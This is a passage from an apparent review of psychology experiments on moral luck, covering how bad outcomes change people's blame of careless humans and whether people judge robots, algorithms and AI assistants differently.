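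Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart story with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Psychologists often compare studies using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the physician's decision, d was 1.10, compared with 0.53 in the original experiment. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77, compared with 0.21. The change to one version per person may explain much of the increase. Participants also had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which drew their attention to the result.

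Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants said that results should count. Only 44 said they should not, and even they showed the effect (d = 0.64). This makes it harder to argue that people who judge by results are breaking their own rules. But the participants answered this question after learning the result and rating the decision, so some may have been defending the ratings they had just given. Others may have thought the question was about the outcomes a physician should consider beforehand.

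### Cushman's two processes

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine under Massachusetts law, while Peter hits a girl and faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison for vehicular manslaughter. Cushman suspected that people find the two men's behaviour equally wrong but still want to punish them differently.

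His first experiment varied three things: whether a person wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would, and whether the harm happened. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether he gets burned or happens to let go in time. Some participants rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, and others rated how much blame she deserved. Each read eight stories with different settings, so nobody saw two endings to the same story. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

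| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What she believed | 62% | 50% |
| What she wanted | 21% | 13% |
| What happened | 3% | 22% |

These percentages depend on how much else varies between the stories, and Cushman's ranged from innocent welding to deliberate burning, so the 3% does not mean that results hardly matter to judgments of wrongness. If every story had been about equally careless people, the result might have explained nearly all the systematic variation. Comparing the columns is more informative because both groups read the same stories, and results counted for much more when the question was about blame. From a second experiment, Cushman concluded that judgments of punishment follow the same pattern as blame.

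Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In the first, people start from an action and consider the state of mind behind it, which largely determines how wrong they think the action was. Blame and punishment also depend on a second process, in which people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. A later experiment supports the idea that the two processes compete. When someone tries to cause harm and fails, people blame her less if the same harm then happens in some other way than if it never happens. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand and fails, and he then burns it on a stove. Her attempt was just as bad as if he had gone home unhurt. But people looking for the cause of the burn find the stove, and this seems to draw their attention away from what Jenny tried to do.

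If Cushman is right, many people would say that Alder and Birch acted equally wrongly but that Alder deserves more blame. In a recent review, Kupfer (2026, *Mental states*) agrees that people rely mainly on states of mind when they judge wrongness, but adds that they may infer a worse state of mind from a bad result. In that case, the result affects blame partly by changing what people believe about the person.

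### The bathtub and the toymaker

Kneer and Machery used the same stories in both designs to test whether people hold the difference intuition. In the first story, Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes that he will, and leaves for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but when she returns, her son is still standing where she left him.

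In the between-subjects experiment, 196 people each read about one of the mothers. They rated how wrong and how impermissible it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy she was for leaving him, and how much punishment she deserved. In the within-subjects experiment, another 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers.

| Judgment | Effect of the death when each person read one story (d) | People who rated the mothers equally after reading both |
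|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% |

The 0.39 figure for blame is probably a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.30. The effect on permissibility was small enough to be due to chance.

People who read one story blamed Anna somewhat more than Beth, but nearly nine in ten of those who read both blamed them equally. Over a third of those who read both, however, gave the mothers different punishments. Kneer and Machery then asked a third group of 89 people directly whether Anna was "just as blameworthy" as Beth for leaving her son. Again 87% agreed, and 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment.

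Kneer and Machery conclude that very few people hold the difference intuition about blame, and they suggest that even those few people's answers might be statistical noise. This suggestion is doubtful because careless answers would raise Beth's rating as often as Anna's, yet the people who read both stories blamed Anna more on average, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. A small minority probably thinks that the drowning makes Anna more blameworthy.

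Their second story is closer to the careless version of Alder and Birch. John, a toymaker, switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the problem is over and does not have the paint tested. The paint contains lead, and three children die. Frank does the same, but his paint is safe. The lead was already in John's paint when he skipped the test, like the odd dates in the records of Alder's customer, whereas Anna's bad luck was something her son did afterwards. The results for the two stories were still similar. Among 254 people who read about only one toymaker, the effect was 0.33 for blame and 1.07 for punishment. Of 320 who read about both, 83% blamed the toymakers equally, but only 55% gave them equal punishment.

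The wording of the questions limits what these percentages can show. Participants judged how blameworthy Anna was for leaving her son alone, not for his death. Someone who agrees with Hartman could answer that Anna and Beth are equally to blame for leaving, and still believe that Anna is to blame for the death and therefore more to blame overall. Zimmerman would give the same answer about leaving, so that answer doesn't show which of the two views a participant holds.

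Kneer and Machery asked a more general question that avoids this difficulty. They described two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, but by chance only one of them causes something very bad. Of the 320 people who had compared the toymakers, 83% agreed that both people are equally blameworthy, and 64% agreed that they deserve equal punishment. In a separate group of 121 people who had not read any stories first, about three quarters agreed that both are equally blameworthy. These responses are better evidence against a widespread difference intuition than the answers about Anna and Beth.

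The wording may also explain why these findings differ from Cushman's, in which judgments of blame followed the same pattern as judgments of punishment. Cushman asked how much "blame" a person deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the person was for a particular act. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) suggests that people may take the first question to be about the harm and the second to be about the conduct. A reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for his driving, but there is no harm to blame him for. On this reading, the two sets of results do not conflict, because participants were answering different questions.

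### Why a single bad result increases blame

Kneer and Machery also investigated why the result matters when people read only one story. They gave 566 people either Anna's story or Beth's and asked how probable an accident had been. Anna's readers said 59% on average, and Beth's said 47%. Anna's readers also agreed more strongly that she should have believed an accident was highly probable, which is a judgment of negligence. But the two groups did not differ noticeably over what the mothers had actually known or believed.

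Both percentages are implausibly high estimates of how often such absences end in an accident, but the difference between them matters more. The data fit a chain in which a drowning makes people think an accident was more probable, which makes them think Anna was more negligent, which makes them judge her more harshly. In the toymaker experiment, once the analysis controlled for judged probability and negligence, the outcome had no detectable further effect on judgments of wrongness or blame, but it still had a large effect on punishment.

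This kind of analysis cannot prove which judgment came first. In the bathtub experiment, people judged the mother before answering questions about probability and negligence. They might have condemned Anna because a child had died and then called her negligent to justify it. The psychologist Mark Alicke has long argued that blame works this way.

Nobes and colleagues tested Alicke's view with a story from his own research, about a man named Peter Garmess. Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs while his family is away, and kills someone in his daughter's bedroom without finding out who it is. When Alicke and a colleague used the story in 1989, participants gave Garmess an average punishment of 2.53 out of 10 if the dead man was a burglar and 4.53 if he was an innocent friend.

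Nobes and colleagues varied how careless Garmess was as well as what happened. In their second experiment, with 241 people, he had a gun, had a baseball bat, or was unarmed and called out, which startled the other man into falling down the stairs. In one ending the man was a burglar who escaped unharmed, and in the other he was the daughter's boyfriend, who died. Participants thought Garmess was much more negligent when he had a gun than when he was unarmed, and they judged him more harshly for it even when the ending was the same. This is hard to explain if people judge negligence only to justify blame they have already decided on. Nobes and colleagues accept that blame may also have some influence on judgments of negligence.

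They also found that people punished Garmess severely only if he had been negligent and the boyfriend had died. When he was armed and the burglar got away, people still considered him negligent and blameworthy but gave him little or no punishment. Nagel's rough product of fault and harm fits participants' judgments of punishment much better than their judgments of blame. The earlier driver studies in *They should have known better* followed the same pattern. In those stories, a woman drives through a pile of leaves that hides either sticks or two children. According to Nobes and colleagues, 3% of participants wanted to jail her when she ran over sticks, and 80% wanted to jail her for at least several months when she ran over the children.

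In one ending of the Garmess experiment an innocent man died, and in the other a burglar survived, so participants may have been reacting partly to who the man was. The leaf-pile studies do not have this weakness.

In the unarmed version, where Garmess only called out, the boyfriend's death made no clear difference to how people judged Garmess. This suggests that they would not blame a careful Alder more than a careful Birch in the two-firms example. But only about 80 people read the unarmed version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. An American study in 2004 did find a slight increase in blame with a similar story. Kneer and Skoczeń also say, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, that readers of one story tend to blame a driver more if a child jumps in front of his car and dies, even though he was alert and kept to the speed limit. Perhaps readers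 who learn of a death do not fully believe that the driver was careful.

Most participants in these experiments were American or British, and there is some evidence that people elsewhere judge differently. Two cross-cultural studies, published in 2016 and 2019, used a story in which a man at a crowded party trips and bruises a seated stranger's eye. In the 2019 study, Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than failed attempts to do harm. The researchers inferred that Yasawans give more weight to results than to intentions. Nobes and colleagues reply that Yasawans may instead be especially strict about carelessness, such as not looking where one is going. Neither study measured judgments of negligence, so both explanations are possible.

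Countries may also differ over what counts as careless. When Canadians judged Garmess, the victim's identity affected blame only if Garmess had used a gun. When Americans judged him, it affected blame whether he had used a gun or a bat. In a third experiment, where most participants were British, it affected blame more when he had used a bat. Nobes and colleagues suspect that attitudes to guns partly explain these differences, though the three experiments took place decades apart.

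### Whether the outcome effect is a mistake

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more probable once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a story had ended and asking them to guess what probability people who did not know the ending would give that outcome. Their guesses were higher than the estimates such people actually gave. Kneer and Machery think readers of Anna's story make the same mistake and correct it when they can also see Beth's. They compare the mistake to misreading "The old man the boat", which sounds ungrammatical until one notices that "man" is the verb.

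Kneer and Skoczeń used ten experiments with 2,043 people to try to show that blaming unlucky people more is a mistake. In their main story, a farmer houses strawberry pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She normally pays for flood protection, but this year she spends the money on new kitchens. Either the river stays low all season, or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Compared with people who read the other ending, those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and considered the farmer more negligent and more blameworthy. The effect was much smaller when the same people judged both endings, and Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence of bias.

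Nobes and colleagues think people may be updating their views reasonably. Someone who reads that the noise upstairs came from a friend learns of a possibility that Garmess ought to have considered, while someone who reads that Garmess killed a burglar may never think of it. Reading both endings would alert everyone to this possibility, which would shrink the effect even if nobody was biased. The difference between the two designs therefore cannot show whether the effect is a mistake.

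The size of the effect does not settle the matter either. Suppose a reader thinks that the probability of an accident in Anna's situation was either 30% or 70%, and considers the two equally likely. After learning that an accident happened, she should think there is a 70% chance that the higher figure was right. Her best estimate is then

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

If no accident happened, the same reasoning gives 42%. This 16-point gap is wider than the 12-point gap between Anna's readers and Beth's, and it involves no bias. The philosopher Brian Hedden titled a 2019 paper *Hindsight bias is not a bias*.

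Kneer and Machery's better objection is that negligence depends on the probability of harm at the time of acting. A reader may reasonably raise her estimate of the danger after the drowning, but Anna did not have that evidence when she left the room. Defenders of updating can reply that the drowning is also evidence about what Anna could have known, since a parent should have a good idea of whether her child will stay put. That is plausible for Anna but much less so for the farmer, because in the story nobody saw the downpour coming. People who think the farmer was more negligent because of the downpour have probably made a mistake.

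The third possibility is that people think results matter in themselves, and are neither misjudging the risk nor learning about it from the outcome. Experimenters can test this by telling participants what the risk was. If an expert stated the probability of a flood before the season began, hindsight should distort participants' estimates little, and the outcome should give them little reason to revise those estimates. Participants who believe in moral luck should still blame the farmer more if a flood occurs.

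Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways of reducing the effect of luck on blame. They gave some participants an expert's estimate of the probability of a bad outcome, asked others to estimate the probability themselves before learning the result, and asked others to imagine a different ending. The expert's estimate worked best, though the other two methods helped somewhat. This suggests that most people who blame the unlucky person more do so because of what they believe about the risk. It does not show whether those beliefs are biased or reasonable, because an expert's estimate would reduce the effect in either case.

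People probably do believe that results should affect punishment. In one of the flood experiments, judgments of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment, and Kneer and Skoczeń do not regard the rest as a bias. Even when they saw both cases, a substantial minority said that the unlucky person should be punished more. But they may have had reasons other than desert. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people's urge to punish harm serves to warn others against causing it, although people seldom think of it that way.

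Another explanation is that people blame others for having false beliefs. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* describes a bathtub story in which a father, Mitch, has good reason to believe that his son will stay out of the water. Participants found Mitch more blameworthy when this belief was false, even if no harm followed. Kneer and Machery set this explanation aside, partly because negligent people often have no belief about the danger. But in their own story, Anna believes that her son will wait, and this belief turns out to be false. So some of the extra blame Anna received may have been for her false belief rather than for the death.

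### What surveys can show about desert

These experiments weaken some arguments for moral luck. If people resent Anna more than Beth because they overestimate the danger, their resentment is poor evidence that Anna is more blameworthy, and Moore needs other support for his view. Domsky's objection to Wolf has a similar problem, since most people who compare two equally careless agents do not say that the one who caused harm is more to blame. Domsky himself co-wrote a 2015 paper in which, according to Kneer and Machery, 85% of participants in one study and 63% in another rejected the difference intuition when asked about it directly. The findings fit much better with the evidential account, on which a bad result is only a sign of carelessness.

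These experiments can identify judgments that depend on a factual error. Anyone who blames the farmer more because they think the flood was predictable should reconsider if it was not, whatever their view of moral luck. But the experiments do not show that Anna and Beth deserve equal blame, since a majority can be wrong about that. Likewise, the strength of Hartman's argument from the three assassins does not depend on how many people accept its conclusion. People's answers are also not automatically more accurate when they see both cases. Placing the cases side by side makes the similarities obvious, and some participants may just apply a rule that similar cases should get similar ratings.

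Reporters and jurors seldom have a second case to compare, but they could ask what an independent engineer would have said about the risk on the day Alder released its agent. That estimate would serve the same purpose as the expert's figure in the flood story, and Kneer and Skoczeń recommend that courts seek such estimates more often. Legal training alone does not seem to be enough, as Kneer and Machery cite research in which outcomes influenced what professional judges thought a defendant had known or intended.

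Nobes and colleagues recommend deciding how negligent someone was before considering punishment. They expect this to make the most difference for people who were careless but lucky, whom participants in their studies rarely punished. However, someone would first have to investigate what Birch did, and Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well.

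## Experiments on how results change blame for machines

People who read about a careless act tend to blame the person more if somebody dies. Studies conflict on whether people judge machines the same way. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which suggests that a bad result should count more heavily against a machine than against a human. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), however, participants blamed a robot less when its risky act made people ill than when it hurt nobody. Stuart and Kneer called this the inverse outcome effect.

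A lot of people are willing to blame a robot, even though many philosophers think it makes no sense to do so. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60% to 70% of participants felt comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms.

People might judge a machine more harshly than a human who did the same thing with the same result. This is easily confused with another possibility, that a change in the result affects their judgment of the machine more than their judgment of the human. An experiment tests for moral luck only if it varies the result, and few of the experiments do.

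### The politician, the algorithm and the tsunami

Hidalgo and colleagues recruited 5,904 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them dozens of short stories. Each story had a human version and a machine version that were otherwise identical, and the researchers randomly gave each participant one or the other. About 150 to 200 people rated each version on several questions, including how harmful, how intentional, and how morally wrong or right the action was.

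In one set of stories, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can try to evacuate everyone, which has a 50% chance of success, or can save half the town for certain. On average, the gamble saves as many people as the safe option:

0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000.

Some participants read that the gamble failed and many people died, some that it succeeded and everyone lived, and some that the decision-maker took the safe option.

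After a failed gamble, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and thought the politician's decision was more morally right. Hidalgo and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), with 0.5 as neutral. The average rating was below 0.5 for the politician's failed gamble and above 0.5 for the algorithm's. When the decision-maker took the safe option, participants rated the politician and the algorithm about equally. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

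Hidalgo and colleagues think participants gave the politician credit for trying to save everyone but saw the algorithm as a defective system. That is a plausible account of the failed gamble. But participants also rated the politician much more favourably when the gamble succeeded, so the algorithm did worse whichever way the gamble turned out. Some invented ratings show why this matters:

| | Gamble fails | Gamble succeeds | Difference |
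|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Algorithm | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, people would judge the algorithm more harshly than the politician after both endings, but the ending would change their judgments of both by the same amount. The difference in the last column would have to be larger for the algorithm to show that people judge machines more by results than they judge humans. In their discussion, Hidalgo and colleagues compare the politician with the algorithm after each ending, but they do not compare these differences.

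Participants also rated the algorithm's failed gamble as more harmful than the politician's, although the town suffered the same disaster in both cases, so their ratings of harm depended on more than the outcome.

### The model behind "intentions and outcomes"

Hidalgo and colleagues' general conclusion comes mostly from a statistical model that they fitted to more than 27,000 individual responses from many stories. It predicts how wrong a participant will think an action is (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) the same participant thinks it is, all on scales from 0 to 1:

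W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + individual differences + error.

The term HI, which multiplies harm by intention, allows harm to matter more when an action seems deliberate. Hidalgo and colleagues estimated the three coefficients separately for machines and humans. One version of the model gave these values:

| | Harm (B₁) | Intention (B₂) | Harm × intention (B₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
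| Humans | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

In a pure accident, I is zero. Going from no harm to extreme harm then adds 0.345 to the wrongness of a machine's action but only 0.182 to that of a human's. In a fully deliberate act, the same change adds

0.345 + 0.303 = 0.648 for a machine, and

0.182 + 0.513 = 0.695 for a human.

Harm therefore counts for more with machines than with humans, unless the act seems quite deliberate (rated above about 0.78 for intention). Intention also affects judgments of humans more than judgments of machines. When harm is extreme, a fully deliberate act is rated 0.350 more wrong than a pure accident if a human does it, and 0.135 more wrong if a machine does.

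The label "intentions and outcomes" is reasonable, but it exaggerates this difference. Perceived harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained at most 2%. In Hidalgo's model, intent matters less when people judge machines than when they judge humans, but it still matters, although he called it irrelevant for machines in his Scientific American article, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*.

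The model also doesn't measure the effect of luck. Most of the variation in harm is between stories, such as one about plagiarised song lyrics and one about a car crash, that differ in far more than their results. And since each participant rated harm, intention and wrongness together, somebody who disapproved of an action might have rated it higher on all three. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that whether the agent is a human or a machine affects all three ratings, and they call it a "heroic assumption" to use the ratings together in this way.

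Their data also suggest another reason why people judge machines harshly in accidents. Participants tended to see human actions as either clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, but put machine actions somewhere in between. For example, when a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and hit someone, they saw more intention in a self-driving car than in a human driver. Some of the harsher judgment may therefore come from doubts about whether the harm was an accident, and not from giving more weight to the injury. Kupfer suggests that people consider mental states when the benefits outweigh the effort. If so, they may rely less on intention when judging machines because a machine's intentions are hard to work out.

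"Judging by outcomes" can also mean preferring the choice with the best expected consequences. Hidalgo and colleagues describe an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot diverts it towards one. Participants blamed the repairman for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been chance. Even if the original finding is right, it is about which choice people want a machine to make, and someone could want robots to save the most lives without blaming a robot for bad luck.

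### Machines that seem to plan

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether the difference depends on what kind of mind people think a machine has. They distinguished agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. They analysed the answers of 625 people in the UK, who each read a description of Alice, either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants then rated her actions in nine stories, most of them from the earlier book.

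Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar model to these ratings. At an intention rating of 0.2, which was the median, their simplified equations give the following effects of going from no harm to extreme harm:

| | Increase in wrongness |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.204 + 0.226 × 0.2 = 0.249 |
| High-agency machine | 0.215 + 0.310 × 0.2 = 0.277 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.380 |

When participants thought Alice could plan and act, they judged her much more like they judged a human. Whether they thought she could feel made no consistent difference. If this is right, people may judge a scheduling agent that phones patients and rearranges appointments more like a clerk than like ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues warn that a company could also influence how people judge its machine's mistakes by describing the machine differently.

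The experiment supports the claim that people weigh perceived harm and intention differently for humans and machines, although the effects were mostly smaller than in the book. It has the same limitation when used to test luck, because no story had two endings. The tsunami story, for example, always ended in failure.

### The robot and the fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer varied the result. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with AI that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In one ending, a dry season leaves the pollution undiluted and many people become seriously ill. In the other, heavy rain dilutes it and nobody becomes seriously ill. Jarvis does not control the weather, so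 the endings differ only in resultant luck.

The story had 12 versions (three kinds of agent, two states of knowledge and two results). The 513 people in the United States who remained after exclusions each read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each factor explained, leaving aside the variation explained by the others.

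| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Kind of agent | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Result | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Kind of agent × result | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Whether the agent knew about the pollution affected blame far more than anything else, for the robot as well as for the human and the company. The result seems to have had almost no effect on blame overall, partly because it had opposite effects on different agents. When the human or the company did not know about the pollution, participants blamed them more if people fell ill. Participants blamed the robot less if people fell ill, whether or not it had known. The last row of the table shows how much the effect of the result depended on the kind of agent.

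Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people are hurt, participants want to find a human who can take responsibility, and hold back from blaming the robot because that might seem to end the search. When nobody is hurt, there is no need to search, and they blame the robot about as much as they would blame a human. This would be an intuitive response to a responsibility gap. The experiment could not test this explanation because participants answered questions only about Jarvis, so it did not show whether those who blamed the robot less blamed Shill & Co. more.

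Another possibility is that participants doubted the robot's knowledge after a harm. When the story stated that the robot knew about the pollution, participants were somewhat less inclined to agree with this if people fell ill. That could explain why they also blamed the robot less, but the evidence is weak because the effect of the result on judgments of knowledge did not clearly differ between the robot, the human and the company.

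Stuart and Kneer also asked whether participants really meant that a robot "knew" something. They offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, and participants did not prefer these for the robot. But all the wordings appeared on one screen, and agreement with "knew" in quotation marks had a correlation of 0.97 with agreement with plain "knew", so participants may not have noticed the distinction.

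The inverse outcome effect could matter for systems that learn from people's feedback. Stuart and Kneer worry that if people blame an AI system less when it does more harm, the system could learn to prefer riskier actions. Developers could avoid this by training the system on ratings that people give its decisions before anyone knows the results.

### Whether the inverse outcome effect is real

Stuart and Kneer did not predict the inverse outcome effect. In an earlier version of *Guilty Artificial Minds*, they expected only that people would blame humans most, companies less and robots least. Because the effect was unexpected and appeared in a single story, with about 45 people reading each robot version, it could easily be a coincidence.

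The statistics are also borderline. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The p-value for the drop in blame after harm was 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it did not. These two comparisons involved different people and pointed the same way, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard technique, gives a p-value of about 0.008. But this overstates the evidence, because Stuart and Kneer noticed the pattern after making many comparisons.

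The evidence is much stronger that the result affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the human and the company (p < 0.001). But this difference could exist even if harm increased blame for the human and the company and had no effect on blame for the robot.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, by Kneer and Stuart, reports a later experiment that used the fertiliser story again, with 347 participants. Jarvis was always a robot that was aware of a 20% chance of pollution, and the versions varied its abilities and the result. Participants blamed the robot about equally whether or not anyone was harmed (p = 0.418). The effect in the original experiment was around 0.4 in Cohen's d, judging from its p-value and group sizes. With about 170 people reading each ending, the later experiment would very probably have detected an effect that large.

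The stated risk of 20% makes this finding stronger evidence against the inverse outcome effect. Like the expert's estimate in the flood story, it should weaken the ordinary outcome effect, so any tendency to blame robots less after harm should have been easier to see. But participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved "for using the new fertilizer", while the original question was about blame in general. The new wording may have made them focus on the decision and ignore the illness. The experiment also had no human Jarvis, so it cannot show whether the outcome would have mattered more for a person.

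Experiments on self-driving cars even suggest the opposite effect. According to Stuart and Kneer, J. W. Hong found in 2020 that people blame AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that the difference grows with the amount of harm. Hong compared more harm with less, rather than harm with a lucky escape, but the finding still makes it hard to believe that people generally blame machines less for worse results.

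### Credit for warnings that work

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning assistant. The assistant either was inactive or gave a warning, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the car either crashed or did not. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100.

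Participants rated the active assistant 86 points higher when there was no crash than when there was one, a very large difference (d = 1.64). Their average rating of the driver differed by only three points. They gave the assistant a share of responsibility even though most of them described it as a tool. Another 194 people read about a crash in a car with a non-AI warning system. Whether that system was active made no clear difference to how responsible they held it or the driver.

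Longin and colleagues say that these findings fit the inverse outcome effect, because in both experiments people held a machine less responsible after a bad result. But their participants were giving the assistant credit for helping to avoid a crash, while the lucky fertiliser robot had done nothing to earn credit, since rain saved the people nearby. An assistant that gives a warning has also done its job, just as a smoke alarm has even if somebody ignores it. There may be little to blame the assistant for if the driver crashes anyway, and it is consistent to still give it credit when the driver avoids a crash.

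The effect may not be specific to machines either. Longin and colleagues mention research in which people also considered human advisers more responsible for good results than for bad ones. The driver is a poor comparison for the assistant because the driver controls the car, whereas the assistant only gives a warning. A passenger who shouts the same warning would be a better comparison. Longin and colleagues ran the crash and no-crash stories in separate stages instead of assigning people to the endings at random, which makes the comparison between the endings less reliable.

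### Robots, ordinary machines and broken norms

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, studied how much difference it makes to call a machine a robot. In one of their stories, a worker at a car factory is repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod impales his shoulder. All participants read the same story, except that some read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod and others that "a fabrication machine" was.

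The first experiment had 145 participants and 24 such stories. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines. In a second experiment, with 143 participants, the difference was 0.35 points. In both experiments, participants also thought robots had more agency, which statistically accounted for at least part of the extra blame. Dawtry and Callan's measure of blame included agreement that the robot or machine had caused the accident, so these ratings mix moral judgments with causal ones.

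A third experiment avoided that problem by leaving out the question about causation. Dawtry and Callan asked 282 people about a military robot that fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances during a raid in which a girl was fatally wounded. The robot's average blame rating was 3.53 when they described it as more sophisticated and 2.95 when they described it as less sophisticated.

People therefore seem to blame a machine more if they think it can plan and make decisions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people judge such machines more like they judge humans. But every story in Dawtry and Callan's experiments ended in harm, so the experiments show who or what people blame for a bad result, not how much the result affects blame.

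Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, compared humans and machines more directly. In their stories about driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. Each agent either broke a relevant norm or followed it. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it. The first two studies found no difference in this effect between humans and machines.

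If that is right, people hold machines to the same standards of conduct as humans, at least when a machine clearly acts for itself. They would blame a scheduling agent for ignoring an instruction to pass unreadable dates to a clerk much as they would blame an employee. But a study can fail to find a difference because it is too small. Meier and colleagues also asked how people divide blame for a harm, so their findings don't show whether people would blame a machine less for breaking the same norm without causing harm.

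*Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* covers a broader range of wrongs, including unfairness, betrayal and oppression. Across 18 stories, people blamed artificial agents less than humans, and blame for artificial agents depended more on the agent's ability and intention for every kind of wrong except harm. This is evidence against the idea that people judge machines only by outcomes, although harm may be an exception.

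### Why the findings conflict

The experiments differ so much that some of their results may only appear to conflict. The table lists the main things each experiment varied and what its participants judged.

| Experiments | What varied | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidalgo and colleagues | Human or machine, and the result in the disaster stories | Wrongness, harm and intention |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human or machine, and the machine's apparent mind | Wrongness, harm and intention |
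| Stuart and Kneer | Human, company or robot; knowledge; result | Wrongness, blame and mental states |
| Kneer and Stuart | The robot's abilities and the result | Wrongness, blame and knowledge |
| Longin and colleagues | Whether the assistant was active, and the result | Responsibility, including blame and praise |
| Dawtry and Callan | Robot or ordinary machine, or the robot's sophistication | Agency and blame |
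| Meier and colleagues | Human or machine, and whether it broke a norm | Blame and causal responsibility |

Only Hidalgo and colleagues' disaster stories and Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story put a human and a machine in the same role and varied the result. Even these are difficult to compare, because Hidalgo and colleagues asked how wrong an action was, while the inverse outcome effect is about blame. Stuart and Kneer's participants thought it was about equally wrong for a robot and a human to use the fertiliser, but they blamed the robot less. People can think a machine did something wrong without thinking it is the right thing to blame.

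The stories also give people different reasons for their judgments. A politician who tries to save a town may get credit for good intentions even if the attempt fails, whereas nobody in the fertiliser story is trying to save anyone. The fertiliser story also names a company that owns the robot, so participants can blame the company instead, while the tsunami story mentions nobody behind the algorithm. If people blame robots less after harm because they are looking for a human to blame, the effect should be stronger when the story includes an obvious human or company.

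Hidalgo and colleagues' model conflicts with the inverse outcome effect that Stuart and Kneer found, unless the difference between wrongness and blame explains the conflict. The model predicts that harm makes a robot's act look worse, but Stuart and Kneer's participants tended to blame the robot less after harm. The model might explain part of this finding, because it implies that when an act seems very deliberate, harm adds slightly less to the wrongness of a machine's action than to that of a human's. A robot that knowingly pollutes the groundwater might seem deliberate enough. But participants also tended to blame the robot less after harm when it did not know about the pollution, and then its act should not have seemed deliberate.

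### An experiment that would decide between them

A better test would give a human and a machine the same job, information and known risk, and vary only the result. Suppose a hospital's scheduler is either a clerk or an AI agent. The scheduler cannot tell what a date in an old record means and guesses instead of asking for help. The hospital has already found that one in 10 such guesses is wrong. This guess is wrong, and an urgent appointment is lost. In one version the patient dies, and in the other she phones to ask about the appointment and a doctor sees her the same day.

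Each participant would read one version and rate how wrong it was to guess, how much blame the scheduler deserves for guessing, and how much blame it deserves overall. Some versions would mention the firm that supplied the clerk or the agent, and others would not. The most important quantity would be

The difference between how much the result changes the agent's blame and how much it changes the clerk's is (agent's blame after the death − agent's blame after the lucky escape) − (clerk's blame after the death − clerk's blame after the lucky escape).

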